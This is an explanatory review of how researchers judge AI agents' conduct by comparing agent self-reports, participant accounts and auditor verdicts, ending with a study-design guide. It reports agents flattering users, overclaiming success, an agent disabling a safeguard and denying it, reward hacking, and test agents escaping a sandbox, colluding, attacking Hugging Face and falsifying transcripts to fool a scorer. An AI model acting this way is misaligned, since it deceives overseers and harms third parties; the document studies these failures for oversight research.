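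Some of those participants may have described their experience accurately. The assistant's most common tactic was to make people feel good, which it did in 29.8% of its responses about purchases and 45.8% of those about emotional problems. An agent that does this can raise its satisfaction scores while steering people towards a worse choice.

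## What independent auditors misjudge

An agent can't flatter an auditor who took no part in the conversation, but auditors make mistakes for other reasons. "Independent" can mean independent of the developer, the participants' opinions, the agent's own summary or the agent's model family, and an auditor may be independent of only some of these.

### Four kinds of independence

An auditor depends on the developer if the developer pays for the audit, chooses the evidence or edits the findings. Dependence doesn't always make the verdict more favorable. Lita's developers, for example, exposed a serious fault in their own software. Outsiders have less reason to protect an agent, but they may see only the logs that the developer gives them.

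Auditors can learn participants' opinions before reaching a verdict. This happened to the staff who rated Campbell and Fiske's trainees and to the researchers who checked challenged claims for Yang and colleagues, but neither study measured the effect on their verdicts.

The agent's summary is tempting to rely on because it is short and already explains what happened. Advani found that confident wording can sway LLM judges even when the task has failed. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had switched off a safeguard and wrongly denied doing so. An auditor who took the agent's word would have missed that the safeguard had been switched off.

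A judge from the agent's own model family may repeat its mistakes or prefer its style. Panickssery and colleagues found that the better a model recognised its own text, the more it favoured that text, as Park and Choi (2026) note in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* Choosing a judge from another company, as Contreras did, may not remove biases that the judge and the agent share.

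### Judging without the deciding evidence

An auditor can be independent in all four ways and still lack the evidence needed to settle the question. Park and Choi tested this with an agent that edited a website's sign-up pages to increase sign-ups. A simulator the agent couldn't access calculated the number of sign-ups from four page features, such as size and number of steps. In each run, the agent proposed six changes, one at a time. Park and Choi did three runs under each of three arrangements for accepting changes.

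Under one arrangement, the agent itself decided whether to accept a change. Under another, the decision was made by a judge, a stronger model that read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own past verdicts. The judge's instructions were to reject changes by default, and they included a warning that decorative additions could reduce sign-ups. Under the third, the simulator decided, so this arrangement could never accept a change that failed to help.

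The agent claimed an improvement all 54 times, but 56% of its changes left sign-ups the same or reduced them. Park and Choi then repeated the comparison on a task where anyone could check success by looking at the pages. The task had five requirements, including an email field, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The table shows what share of the accepted changes brought no improvement.

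| Who accepted the changes | Success depended on the hidden simulator | Success was visible in the pages |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| The LLM judge | 0.44 | 0.00 |

The published rates for the hidden measure imply that the judge accepted five of the eight changes that helped and four of the ten that didn't. Its sensitivity was 62.5% and its specificity 60%, for a J of about .23, compared with 0 for the agent. With only 18 changes, a judge that guessed could easily have done as well.

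The judge's mistakes were plausible. It accepted a restyled page with a list of benefits that lost 23 sign-ups. It also rejected two rewrites because it thought they had broken some links, though they would have gained 15 and 16 sign-ups. It made no mistakes when it could check the work against stated requirements. The agent kept accepting everything, so seeing the evidence made little difference to its decisions.

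Park and Choi conclude that a better judge can't make up for missing access to the outcome. But the two tasks they compared differed in more than access. The judge had the complete definition of success in the visible task, while in the hidden task it had neither the results nor the formula that produced them. A judge with good data on how visitors respond to web pages might have done better on the hidden task without seeing any of the results.

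The size of the gap also depends on the simulator, whose formula made many attractive additions harmful. Park and Choi claim only that a gap exists, and they describe the study as a pilot. They also disclose that they changed their definition of false progress. The original definition counted only changes that had no effect. Every rate for the hidden measure would then have been zero, because all the bad changes that the agent and the judge accepted there did damage.

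A verdict can be wrong even with access to the outcome if that outcome is a poor measure of what people want. When the agent removed the step that verified email addresses, the simulator recorded seven more sign-ups. The judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified users. In the study, this counts as the judge's error, but a website owner might well have agreed with the judge.

### Labels that follow their rules

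Auditors with thousands of transcripts often rely on detectors, programs that scan each transcript and attach labels such as "the agent checked its result". *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) tested some of these labels. The researchers gave agents school arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong value in about 15% of calls. Because they had planted the errors, they knew the correct value, the value the calculator returned and, in many cases, which value the agent used.

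In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. The agent continued with 6, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the discrepancy, and reached the correct final answer. One detector searched the rest of the transcript for the wrong value and recorded that the agent had recovered. Another counted a result as checked only if the agent entered the same calculation again, so it recorded no check. Both detectors worked as designed, but an auditor who saw only the second label might wrongly conclude that the agent had accepted the calculator's answer without question.

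These quiet replacements made up 10% to 85% of the planted errors whose effect the detector could determine, depending on the model. The rule for checking can also produce false positives, because an agent stuck in a loop repeats its calculations and appears to be checking them.

In some transcripts, neither the wrong value nor the right one appeared again, so the detector could not determine whether the error had mattered. In a pilot with 30 problems per model, this happened for 12 of 17 errors with one model and 56 of 155 with another. Counting these unresolved cases as either recoveries or failures would distort the result.

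Even a label as simple as "correct" can mislead. Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 20 of the 30 pilot problems and hit the step limit on the other ten. Scoring those ten as wrong gives an accuracy of 67%, even though the model was right every time it finished. In a separate chemistry task, Llama 3.1 70B left out the required answer line in 25 of 840 runs, but in 17 of those runs it had stated the correct value in a sentence.

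When people reviewed the labels, those for checking were the least reliable, with a kappa of .29. This may be partly because checks are rare. In the pilot, no model repeated a calculation in more than 11 of its 30 runs.

Adeniji and colleagues recommend publishing each label with the passage that supports it, a note on whether the detector's question applied to that transcript, and any human correction. A reader could then see that the label "no check" meant "no repeated calculation".

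### Auditors that create what they judge

Some automated auditors also create the situation they observe the agent in. In Petri, a tool for such audits, one language model invents a scenario and plays the user and the surrounding software. The target model responds, and a separate judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for a chosen behaviour. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scores change when the auditor model receives extra background material.

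The experiment paired each of two auditor models with each of two target models, with about 20 audits per pair under each condition and a panel of three judges. The clearest effects were on reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. Giving the auditor a real software project for inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairs scored near the minimum with or without the project, so their scores had little room to fall.

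In other audits, the auditor received transcripts of the target model taking a benchmark for reward hacking. This raised the score in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Supplying only the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark produced most of the same increase, so a short description of the behaviour seems to have helped the auditor more than evidence about the target itself did.

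These effects may not carry over to other audits. The increase from the transcripts disappeared when Slater and colleagues framed reward hacking differently, and neither kind of material consistently affected sycophancy or compliance with harmful instructions.

The target models were the same throughout, so a score of 1.7 or 6.1 reflects the auditor's skill at provoking reward hacking as well as the target's tendency to do it. Neither score measures how often the target would reward hack with ordinary users. A low score may mean that the auditor never gave the target a good opportunity to reward hack.

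The lower scores may also have been closer to normal behaviour. In the two pairs where the software project reduced reward hacking, the judges rated the scenarios as more realistic. That is weak support, because the judges agreed very little about realism.

### People who review a machine's verdict

Adding a human reviewer helps only if the reviewer notices when the AI is wrong. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 students to find failures in an AI shopping assistant. Each spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes working with AI helpers, and about half had the helpers first. The helpers suggested messages to send, flagged possible failures and drafted the audit reports.

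The students submitted 150 of the 160 drafts without edits. The detector flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges. In 264 of those, the student recorded the same type of failure as the detector, and in 222 the same severity. With help, students rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical severity, compared with 14% when they worked alone.

High agreement would be fine if the detector was usually right, but nobody judged the exchanges independently. Some participants said the detector caught problems they would have missed, but one said it "wanted to over report".

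The students also seem to have deferred to the detector less than these figures suggest. They counted only 51 of their 310 attempts as successful, so in at least 224 of the flagged exchanges they did not think their attack had worked. They may have kept the detector's label because changing it took effort, or because the detector had found a different problem from the one they were trying to provoke.

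AI help raised the average student's success rate from 4.0% to 14.2%. The students decided what counted as success, so they may have made better attacks or may have just counted more responses as failures. Even the messages they wrote themselves succeeded more often when they had help (12.9% against 4.4%), perhaps because they learned from the suggested attacks or because the detector persuaded them to see more failures. Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help.

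The detector and the shopping assistant both ran on versions of Gemini 2.5, so they may have missed the same problems. If a student adopts the detector's verdict, the audit is recorded as human but contains only the judgement of a model from the same family as the agent. Most of the students had never done this kind of testing, so professional auditors with more time might have edited more. People can also judge badly without a machine's suggestion, as the disagreement between Lita's two coders showed.

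### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

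The investigators had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited written reasoning. OpenAI initially supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of intrusion, but provided a much larger set after METR pointed out gaps. To check how complete that set was, METR drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board.

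METR could not question the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents or search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI chose the period METR investigated, June 26 to July 13. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether training caused such behaviour, work that could take weeks or months.

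METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the report. METR stands by its findings, but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about wording and redaction.

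The people who set the agents their tasks worked for OpenAI, which also developed the agents. METR asked nine OpenAI researchers about their impressions of the agents' behaviour and how the data had been assembled. These conversations helped METR interpret the logs, but they also made its verdict less than fully independent of the participants' opinions.

#### Reasoning and records

METR used the agents' written reasoning to work out their motives. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined because they thought it would help other agents cheat on the test. At least 20% showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. In the cases METR examined, these agents wanted to fool the test's automated scorer and didn't mention fooling people.

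Written reasoning is still the agent's own account, and experiments with planted hints have shown that models can leave out what influenced them. In this case, the agents' conduct offers some support for METR's conclusion that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Days before the attack, they had found a way to produce the answers to their tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got the answers, so stolen ones would have seemed of little use.

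At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, did not show what had really run because agents had falsified tool calls in them. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but METR can't rule out subtler ones. Its automated search also missed some falsified calls that the investigators found by other means.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

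In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that analysed the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second GPT-5.6 Sol agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was. This moved the analysis further from the investigators' own reading. METR saw no sign that either GPT-5.6 Sol agent had lied, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed.

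#### Where OpenAI's account differed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as METR's report, also attributes the incident mainly to the internal research model. Agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it looks, because OpenAI had drawn on METR's work, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report and did not check its claims.

OpenAI's and METR's accounts differ most in what they cover. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May and called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also admitted failing to act on several warning signs. METR's review period excluded the events in May, and METR did not assess how OpenAI had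 responded to warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives that period as only July 7 to 13, which is shorter than the official scope but matches the dates of nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed.

OpenAI also claims in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. METR thought that one type of safeguard, which OpenAI had switched off for the test, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. METR did not test this, so it can't confirm OpenAI's broader claim.

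METR found that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, which is a more specific account of the motive than earlier ones. It conflicts with Fortune (2026), which reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. Fortune also quoted OpenAI's statement that the agents acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", which is compatible with METR's finding because it could cover either motive.

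## Whether the agent's report adds information of its own

METR could not question the model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it isn't clear that the model's answers would have added much to the transcripts. A study needs a reason to question the agent if it already has a record of the events, a human participant's account and an independent auditor's findings.

An agent's self-report should be collected even if it is worthless as evidence, because it is part of the agent's conduct. Users act on what the agent tells them, and nobody can measure overclaiming without collecting the agent's claims. Another possible reason to collect the report is that the agent has privileged access to some information, so its report contains something that the human participants and auditors can't provide.

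An agent can report its behavior accurately without having privileged access to it. Suppose a scheduling agent says that it usually checks the calendar after making a booking, and this matches its logs. The agent may have some access to its own tendencies, but it may also have repeated something true of most assistants, or read its earlier bookings in a transcript still in its context. A researcher can test whether the answer is generic by asking the same question about AI assistants in general, and whether the transcript was enough by giving it to another model and seeing if that model answers equally well.

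### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) turned this reasoning into a test in *Looking Inward*. They count a fact as introspective if a model reports it correctly but a stronger model, given the same question and the first model's training data, does not. Giving the second model all the training data was impractical, so they gave it examples of the first model's behaviour instead.

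The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about what it would do in hypothetical situations. For example, a question might show the start of a list of animals and ask for the second letter of the word Llama would add. Llama had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour. Both models predicted what Llama would do on kinds of task that neither had seen in training, and the researchers ran Llama on the prompts to check the predictions. They then repeated the experiment with the roles reversed.

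| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

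In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about the model itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, which suggests that the model was not just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

The advantage had limits. Before the training, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 32.6% accuracy, about as well as always guessing the most common answer. An agent without such training may therefore show no self-access when a researcher simply asks it a question. Even after training, Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" (74.5% against 76.5%). The trained models also did no better than simple guessing at predicting features of their own long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film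 review they would write.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate the start of their answer internally and then read off the feature they were asked about. That could work for a single word but not for a whole review, which is closer to an agent's conduct over an hour of work. They also acknowledge that anyone who wants to know what a model would do in a simple situation can just run it.

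### Later tests and objections

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that differences in training data or built-in biases between two models may let one predict itself better without introspection. Testing both directions rules out a gap in ability, but not these differences. For example, a model asked which animal most people would add to a list might name the one it would add itself. The same habit would give it a good score on questions about itself, even if it had no information about how it differs from others.

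Some later tests found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on claims about their own behaviour and on claims about each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Self-access may require a more capable model, since GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in Binder's experiment. But *Would this change your answer?* describes earlier results on planted hints as mixed, because Binder and colleagues found no privileged access while Li and colleagues found some.

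Comparison with an outside observer can also show that an apparently successful self-report adds no information of its own. Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could identify its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), follow-up tests found that the model was judging the temperature from the style of its text. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the actual setting. A different model given the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature equally well.

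*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but neither universal nor reliable.

### Changes that leave no trace in the text

In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested introspective awareness in a model by adding a pattern associated with some concept to its hidden activations and asking whether it noticed anything, a method called concept injection. The text alone does not show what the experimenter did, so a model that reliably answers correctly must be using internal information.

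It is hard to tell how much such a success proves. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues review several criticisms in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026). Hahami and colleagues found that an injection can make a model more likely to answer "yes", which would look like detection. Lederman and Mahowald found that models can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying its content.

Rubin and colleagues then tested how hard the task is. They gave the model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its internal processing of one, and asked it which one they had altered. They also trained a simple classifier to answer the same question from the model's activations. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, the rate expected from guessing. By the end of training, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

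The model learned to report the change, but its accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers altered the network a few layers deeper. The classifier also did much better than chance on an untrained network with random weights (37.2%, against 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels). The alteration leaves a trace that is easy to find, and a model could learn to report it without any general ability to inspect its own processing.

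Rubin and colleagues caution that the model may not use the same trace as the classifier, and that an artificial disturbance may be unlike ordinary computation. They also chose the main setting after seeing the results of a wider search. Even in this favourable setting, an auditor with access to the activations would have done better than the model's own report.

### Answers that would fit any assistant

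Researchers usually ask agents about broader tendencies, such as whether they give in to pressure. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, including tests of sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking an organisation's rules. Each evaluation measured how often a model showed a particular behaviour under many conditions. The sycophancy evaluation, for instance, measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when challenged, with exam subjects as the conditions. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions.

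| What the predictor received | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | .04 | .16 (same model, asked about AI agents in general) |
| The model's measured behaviour under other conditions | .19 | .28 (Claude Sonnet 4, given the same history) |
| The exact test questions | .24 | .28 (same model, asked about AI agents in general) |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. Claude Sonnet 4 may have done better with the history because it was more capable than some of the models it was predicting. In a cleaner comparison, models were no better at using their own history than another model's. Their answers about themselves also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own, with an average difference of .02 in favour of their own. The best predictor, at .53, was the average measured behaviour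 of the other models, which does not rely on any model's self-report or prediction.

These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliably measured variation was specific to each model. It was about 4% for questions of capability but about 97% for two evaluations of agents that had to follow a policy. On those two, when models saw the test questions, their predictions about themselves scored .11 and .22, while their answers about AI agents in general scored −.09 and .02. The average of other models' answers about themselves did just as well (.24 and .21), so the advantage over the general answers may not reflect self-knowledge. The models also saw only the opening of each long interaction, so the test may have been too hard for any predictor.

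The one consistent effect of asking in the first person was that models put their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below the rates they gave for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would abandon a correct answer 0% of the time in every exam subject.

Training a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions but also changed its behaviour, so the model's reports partly described how it behaved before the training. In Binder's study, GPT-4o's predictions had reflected a change in its behaviour, but the questions were much simpler.

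#### Reported and observed habits

In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared agents' self-reports with what the agents did on 86 everyday tasks, with software playing the user. An LLM judge labelled each run on 23 habits, such as when the agent asked questions and how it corrected its work. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 83.5% of the cases used to select it.

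Fourteen models then answered a multiple-choice question about each habit ten times, with instructions to report what they usually do and not what an ideal assistant should do.

| Habit | Share of answers that reported it | How often the judge observed it |
|---|---|---|
| Names its own mistake when correcting work | 96.4% | 22.9% |
| Explains conflicting requirements and offers an alternative | 100% | 42.8% |
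| Asks the user questions both before and after its first answer | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Uses the user's circumstances to shape the answer | 100% | 95.9% |
| Keeps to the user's requirements inconsistently across versions | 67.9% | 27.4% |

The percentages exaggerate some of the gaps, because a model that does something 60% of the time should name it as its usual behaviour all ten times. This doesn't explain the gap for admitting mistakes. All 14 models named admission most often as their usual behaviour, with one tie, but it was the most common behaviour of only one. An agent that didn't admit a mistake could have denied it, but it could also have explained what it changed without accepting fault, or revised the work without comment.

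Several of these answers describe what people want from an assistant, so the agent may have given them to look good. That can't explain most of the answers in the last row, where the agent admitted to a fault that the judge observed much less often.

Overall, the habit a model reported most often was also its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the questions, compared with 33.3% for random choice. But the same reports matched the behaviour of the other 13 models on 48.7% of the questions, so they fit the model's own behaviour better by 2.2 percentage points, or about half a question out of 23. Random choice did better than the models (.58 against .48) on a measure that compared the full mix of answers with the full mix of behaviour, because the models tended to repeat one answer while their behaviour varied.

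The models vary widely around this average. Claude Opus 5's reports matched its own behaviour on 56.5% of the questions and other models' on 31.8%. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 69.6% and 51.8%. Six of the 14 models described the others better than themselves. The paper doesn't test whether any of these differences could be due to chance. Even if Opus 5's advantage is real, the model might have learned about its habits from descriptions in its training data. To establish privileged access, researchers would have to give another model the same evidence and show that it describes Opus 5 less accurately.

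### Broad traits and specific intentions

A report can also be useful without privileged access if it predicts conduct with fewer resources than a full test. Contreras looked for this predictive value by comparing 25 models. Two related studies instead varied each model's settings and tested whether its behaviour changed along with its self-report.

The first study, *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits and self-regulation. The models also did tasks adapted from psychology, including a card game that measures risk-taking, and moral dilemmas in which a user disagreed with the model's first answer. Each model completed everything 27 times, with different prompts, random seeds and temperatures.

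Only about 24% of the associations between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling models to be agreeable strongly raised their self-rated agreeableness but had no measurable effect on their sycophancy.

The researchers call this a dissociation between self-reports and behaviour. Agreement with human research is a demanding standard, though, because a trait score could consistently predict a model's behaviour but in a different direction than it does for people. If the tests were sound, chance would make only about 5% of the associations significant, so 24% suggests that the scores were at least somewhat related to behaviour. The study shows more clearly that nobody should read a model's trait score as they would a person's.

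Broad traits only weakly predict specific acts in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the Big Five with questions about attitudes and intentions towards one particular act, based on the theory of planned behaviour. For example, a model is asked whether it intends to flip cards carefully in a specific card game, rather than whether it is cautious. In people, stated intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47.

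The study covered 11 models and four tasks, with about 54 observations for each model and task. In one version, the model answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation. In the other, it did the task in a new conversation with no record of its answers.

| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | .67 | .53 |
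| Resisting pressure to agree | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −.59 | −.66 |

The Big Five never did better than .07 on the first three tasks, so asking about specific acts clearly helped. But much of the improvement depended on the shared conversation. For sycophancy, the questions changed the behaviour they were meant to predict. Models gave fairly similar self-reports in both versions (a correlation of .59), but their behaviour in one version was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (−.02).

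When a model stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes, it produced more of them. This relationship was consistent, so the stated intention is informative, but a user who took it at face value would be misled. Kocielnik and colleagues compare the models to people who try to suppress a bias and end up showing it more.

The honesty results are the best evidence that a self-report can predict later conduct. The researchers treat them as provisional because the design of the honesty questions prevented a clean check for general habits of answering. Across all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour when the two were measured in separate conversations. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more stable but did not restore the correlation for any of the other nine models.

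Neither study had an outside model make the same predictions, so even the .53 for honesty doesn't show that the models had information about themselves that an observer lacked.

### Confessions and rereading the transcript

Questions about past work are different, because the agent can often find the answer in its transcript. In December 2025, OpenAI described an experiment with "confessions", in which a model finishes its answer and then writes a separate report on its conduct. According to The Decoder, the model admits in this report if it made something up or was unsure. OpenAI rewards the confession only for honesty, so admitting a fault should not reduce the model's reward for its main answer.

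The same article from The Decoder gives an example of what a confession might catch. In a study by Oppo's AI team, a research system listed 24 references and reported that it had verified every source, but several links were dead.

A model's confession can be accurate even if the model has no access to its own internal processes, because it may still be able to read the full transcript. The coding agents studied by Xu and colleagues answered direct questions about their work well, but a separate model that read the full record did almost as well.

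Such a confession would still save an auditor time by pointing to the part of a long transcript that needs checking. How much an auditor can rely on it depends on its sensitivity and specificity. AgentHabit shows that a model's claim that it usually admits mistakes is weak evidence that it will, so these rates have to be measured on actual work.

A researcher could test whether a confession adds anything by giving the same transcript to a fresh copy of the model and asking it to list the faults. If the copy found as many, the confession would be convenient but contain nothing new. Training has the same limit if the grader sees only the transcript. The reward can then encourage a model to report visible faults, but the grader can't tell whether a statement about a hidden state is true.

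Uncertainty is the most promising example of a state that an agent could report but a transcript may not show. When an agent writes a precise figure, a reader often can't tell whether the agent was confident or guessing. Binder and colleagues cite work by Kadavath and colleagues that tested whether models could predict which questions they would answer correctly, and whether they predicted this better for themselves than for other models. The results were mixed but generally positive. The models had roughly GPT-3's ability and were answering factual questions, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison with current agents on longer tasks.

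## How to plan a three-source study and interpret disagreement

Researchers can compare reports from an agent, a participant and an auditor only if all three answer the same question about the same session. To learn how far people can trust the scheduling agent from the opening example, researchers could have volunteers each ask it to arrange a call, then collect all three reports for every session.

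### Splitting the report into claims

The agent ends one session with this message: "I checked both calendars and booked your call with the supplier for Thursday at ten, which should suit you. I chose a morning because she prefers them." The message contains at least four claims, and some can be true while others are false. For each claim, the researchers write down what evidence would support or contradict it and who could observe that evidence.

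| Claim | What would support it | What would contradict it | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call is booked for Thursday at ten | An entry with that time and the supplier's name when the session ends | No such entry in any calendar the agent could edit | Participant and auditor |
| The agent checked both calendars first | Successful reads of both calendars in the log before the booking | A complete log without one of those reads | Auditor |
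| The time suits the user | The user says so | The user says it doesn't | Participant |
| The agent chose a morning because the supplier prefers them | In repeat runs without that preference, the agent chooses mornings less often | In those runs, it chooses mornings just as often | Auditor, by experiment |

The last claim is the hardest to settle because the agent may have had two reasons for choosing a morning, and either would have been enough.

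The researchers also set rules in advance for calling a claim supported, contradicted or unresolved, and they record a reason for every unresolved claim, as Lita's auditors did. The rules have to cover cases such as a calendar entry that is tentative or in the wrong time zone. A colleague might delete an entry overnight, so the software should save a copy of the calendar as soon as the session ends.

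*Where the Evidence Lives*, by Lita's developers Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), points out that deciding what evidence would settle a claim is a judgement that somebody should check. Two people could apply the draft rules separately to 20 practice sessions and rewrite any rule they disagree on. The researchers then publish the rules before the main study begins. Contreras registered a plan before collecting data, listed every departure from it, and treated analyses added later as exploratory.

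All three sources should answer the same fixed list of questions about every session, even if the agent never mentioned some of the items. If the list changed to match the agent's message, the auditor could work out what the agent had claimed. Each question needs a "can't tell" option. Participants should also say how they arrived at each answer, for example whether they saw the entry, were told by the agent or assumed it.

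### Keeping the reports apart

The software saves the agent's closing message before anyone responds to it, because an agent may change its account when a user objects. The researchers then ask the listed questions in a separate copy of the conversation so that the questions don't affect the rest of the session. Kocielnik and colleagues found that asking an agent about its intentions can change its later behaviour.

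The participant answers next, before reading the closing message. This removes the most direct way a false report of completion could influence the participant's answers, but the participant still isn't fully independent of the agent, which may have made claims earlier in the conversation.

The auditor receives the user's request, the saved calendar and the log of tool calls, but not the participant's answers or the agent's messages. Leaving out the messages is especially important for LLM judges, because confident wording can raise the scores they give. A different auditor should answer questions that require the messages, such as whether the agent warned the user about a clash.

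Two auditors judge every session separately. If they later discuss a case and agree on one verdict, the researchers still keep both original verdicts, which show how consistently the auditors apply the rules. If one auditor is an LLM judge, the other should be a person, because two models are more likely to make the same errors.

A random code links the three reports of each session. Lita's anonymous questionnaire made such links impossible. This study connects participants' answers with their logs, so it needs their consent. On the consent form, the researchers should state who will see the linked data and when they will destroy the key to the codes. Someone who does no auditing can hold that key. But participants may give politer ratings when they know their answers aren't anonymous. If the agent has falsely reported a real booking, the researchers should send the participant a correction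 as soon as they have collected that participant's answers.

### Measuring how far the agent's summary sways people

In ordinary use, people read the agent's closing message before they judge its work. To measure how the message affects their judgment, the researchers randomly assign half of the participants to read it before answering questions and the other half to read it afterward. The software makes this assignment after saving the message and the calendar, so the assignment can't influence the agent's work.

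Suppose the agent claims a booking in 400 sessions, half of them falsely, and each session has a different participant. The results might look like this:

| | Answered before reading | Read the message first |
|---|---|---|
| Said "booked" when a booking existed | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Said "booked" when none existed | 30 of 100 | 55 of 100 |

The message raises false belief in a booking by 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 13 points either way, but raises recognition of real bookings by only 15 points. Participants who read the message agree with the agent more often, but they are worse at telling real bookings from false ones, as measured by the difference between the two rows, which falls from 50 points to 40.

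The three-way comparison should use participant reports only from the group that answered before reading the agent's message. The other group's answers show what people would believe in ordinary use. The log should also record whether participants opened their calendars, because a confident message may mislead people mainly by making them less likely to check.

This test requires many sessions, because only those with false claims can show how often the message misleads people. In the thousand-session example, the agent failed but reported success in 28% of sessions. At that rate, the researchers would need about 700 sessions to collect 200 false claims. They could collect them faster by using a calendar that sometimes confirms a booking without saving it, but people may find those false claims easier or harder to spot than ordinary ones.

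### Checking the auditor

Researchers also need to test the auditor's verdicts on cases whose outcomes they already know. They create these cases themselves and mix them into the auditor's ordinary work. They include difficult cases, such as an entry on the wrong Thursday or in a second calendar, because the auditor will look more accurate than it is if the test cases are easier than real sessions.

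With 100 cases in which a booking exists and a measured sensitivity of .90, the 95% interval is

.90 ± 1.96 × √(.90 × .10 / 100) ≈ .90 ± .06

Halving that margin would take 400 cases. Measuring specificity requires a separate set of cases in which no booking exists.

These two figures can correct the auditor's overall results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

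true share = (share the auditor accepts + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

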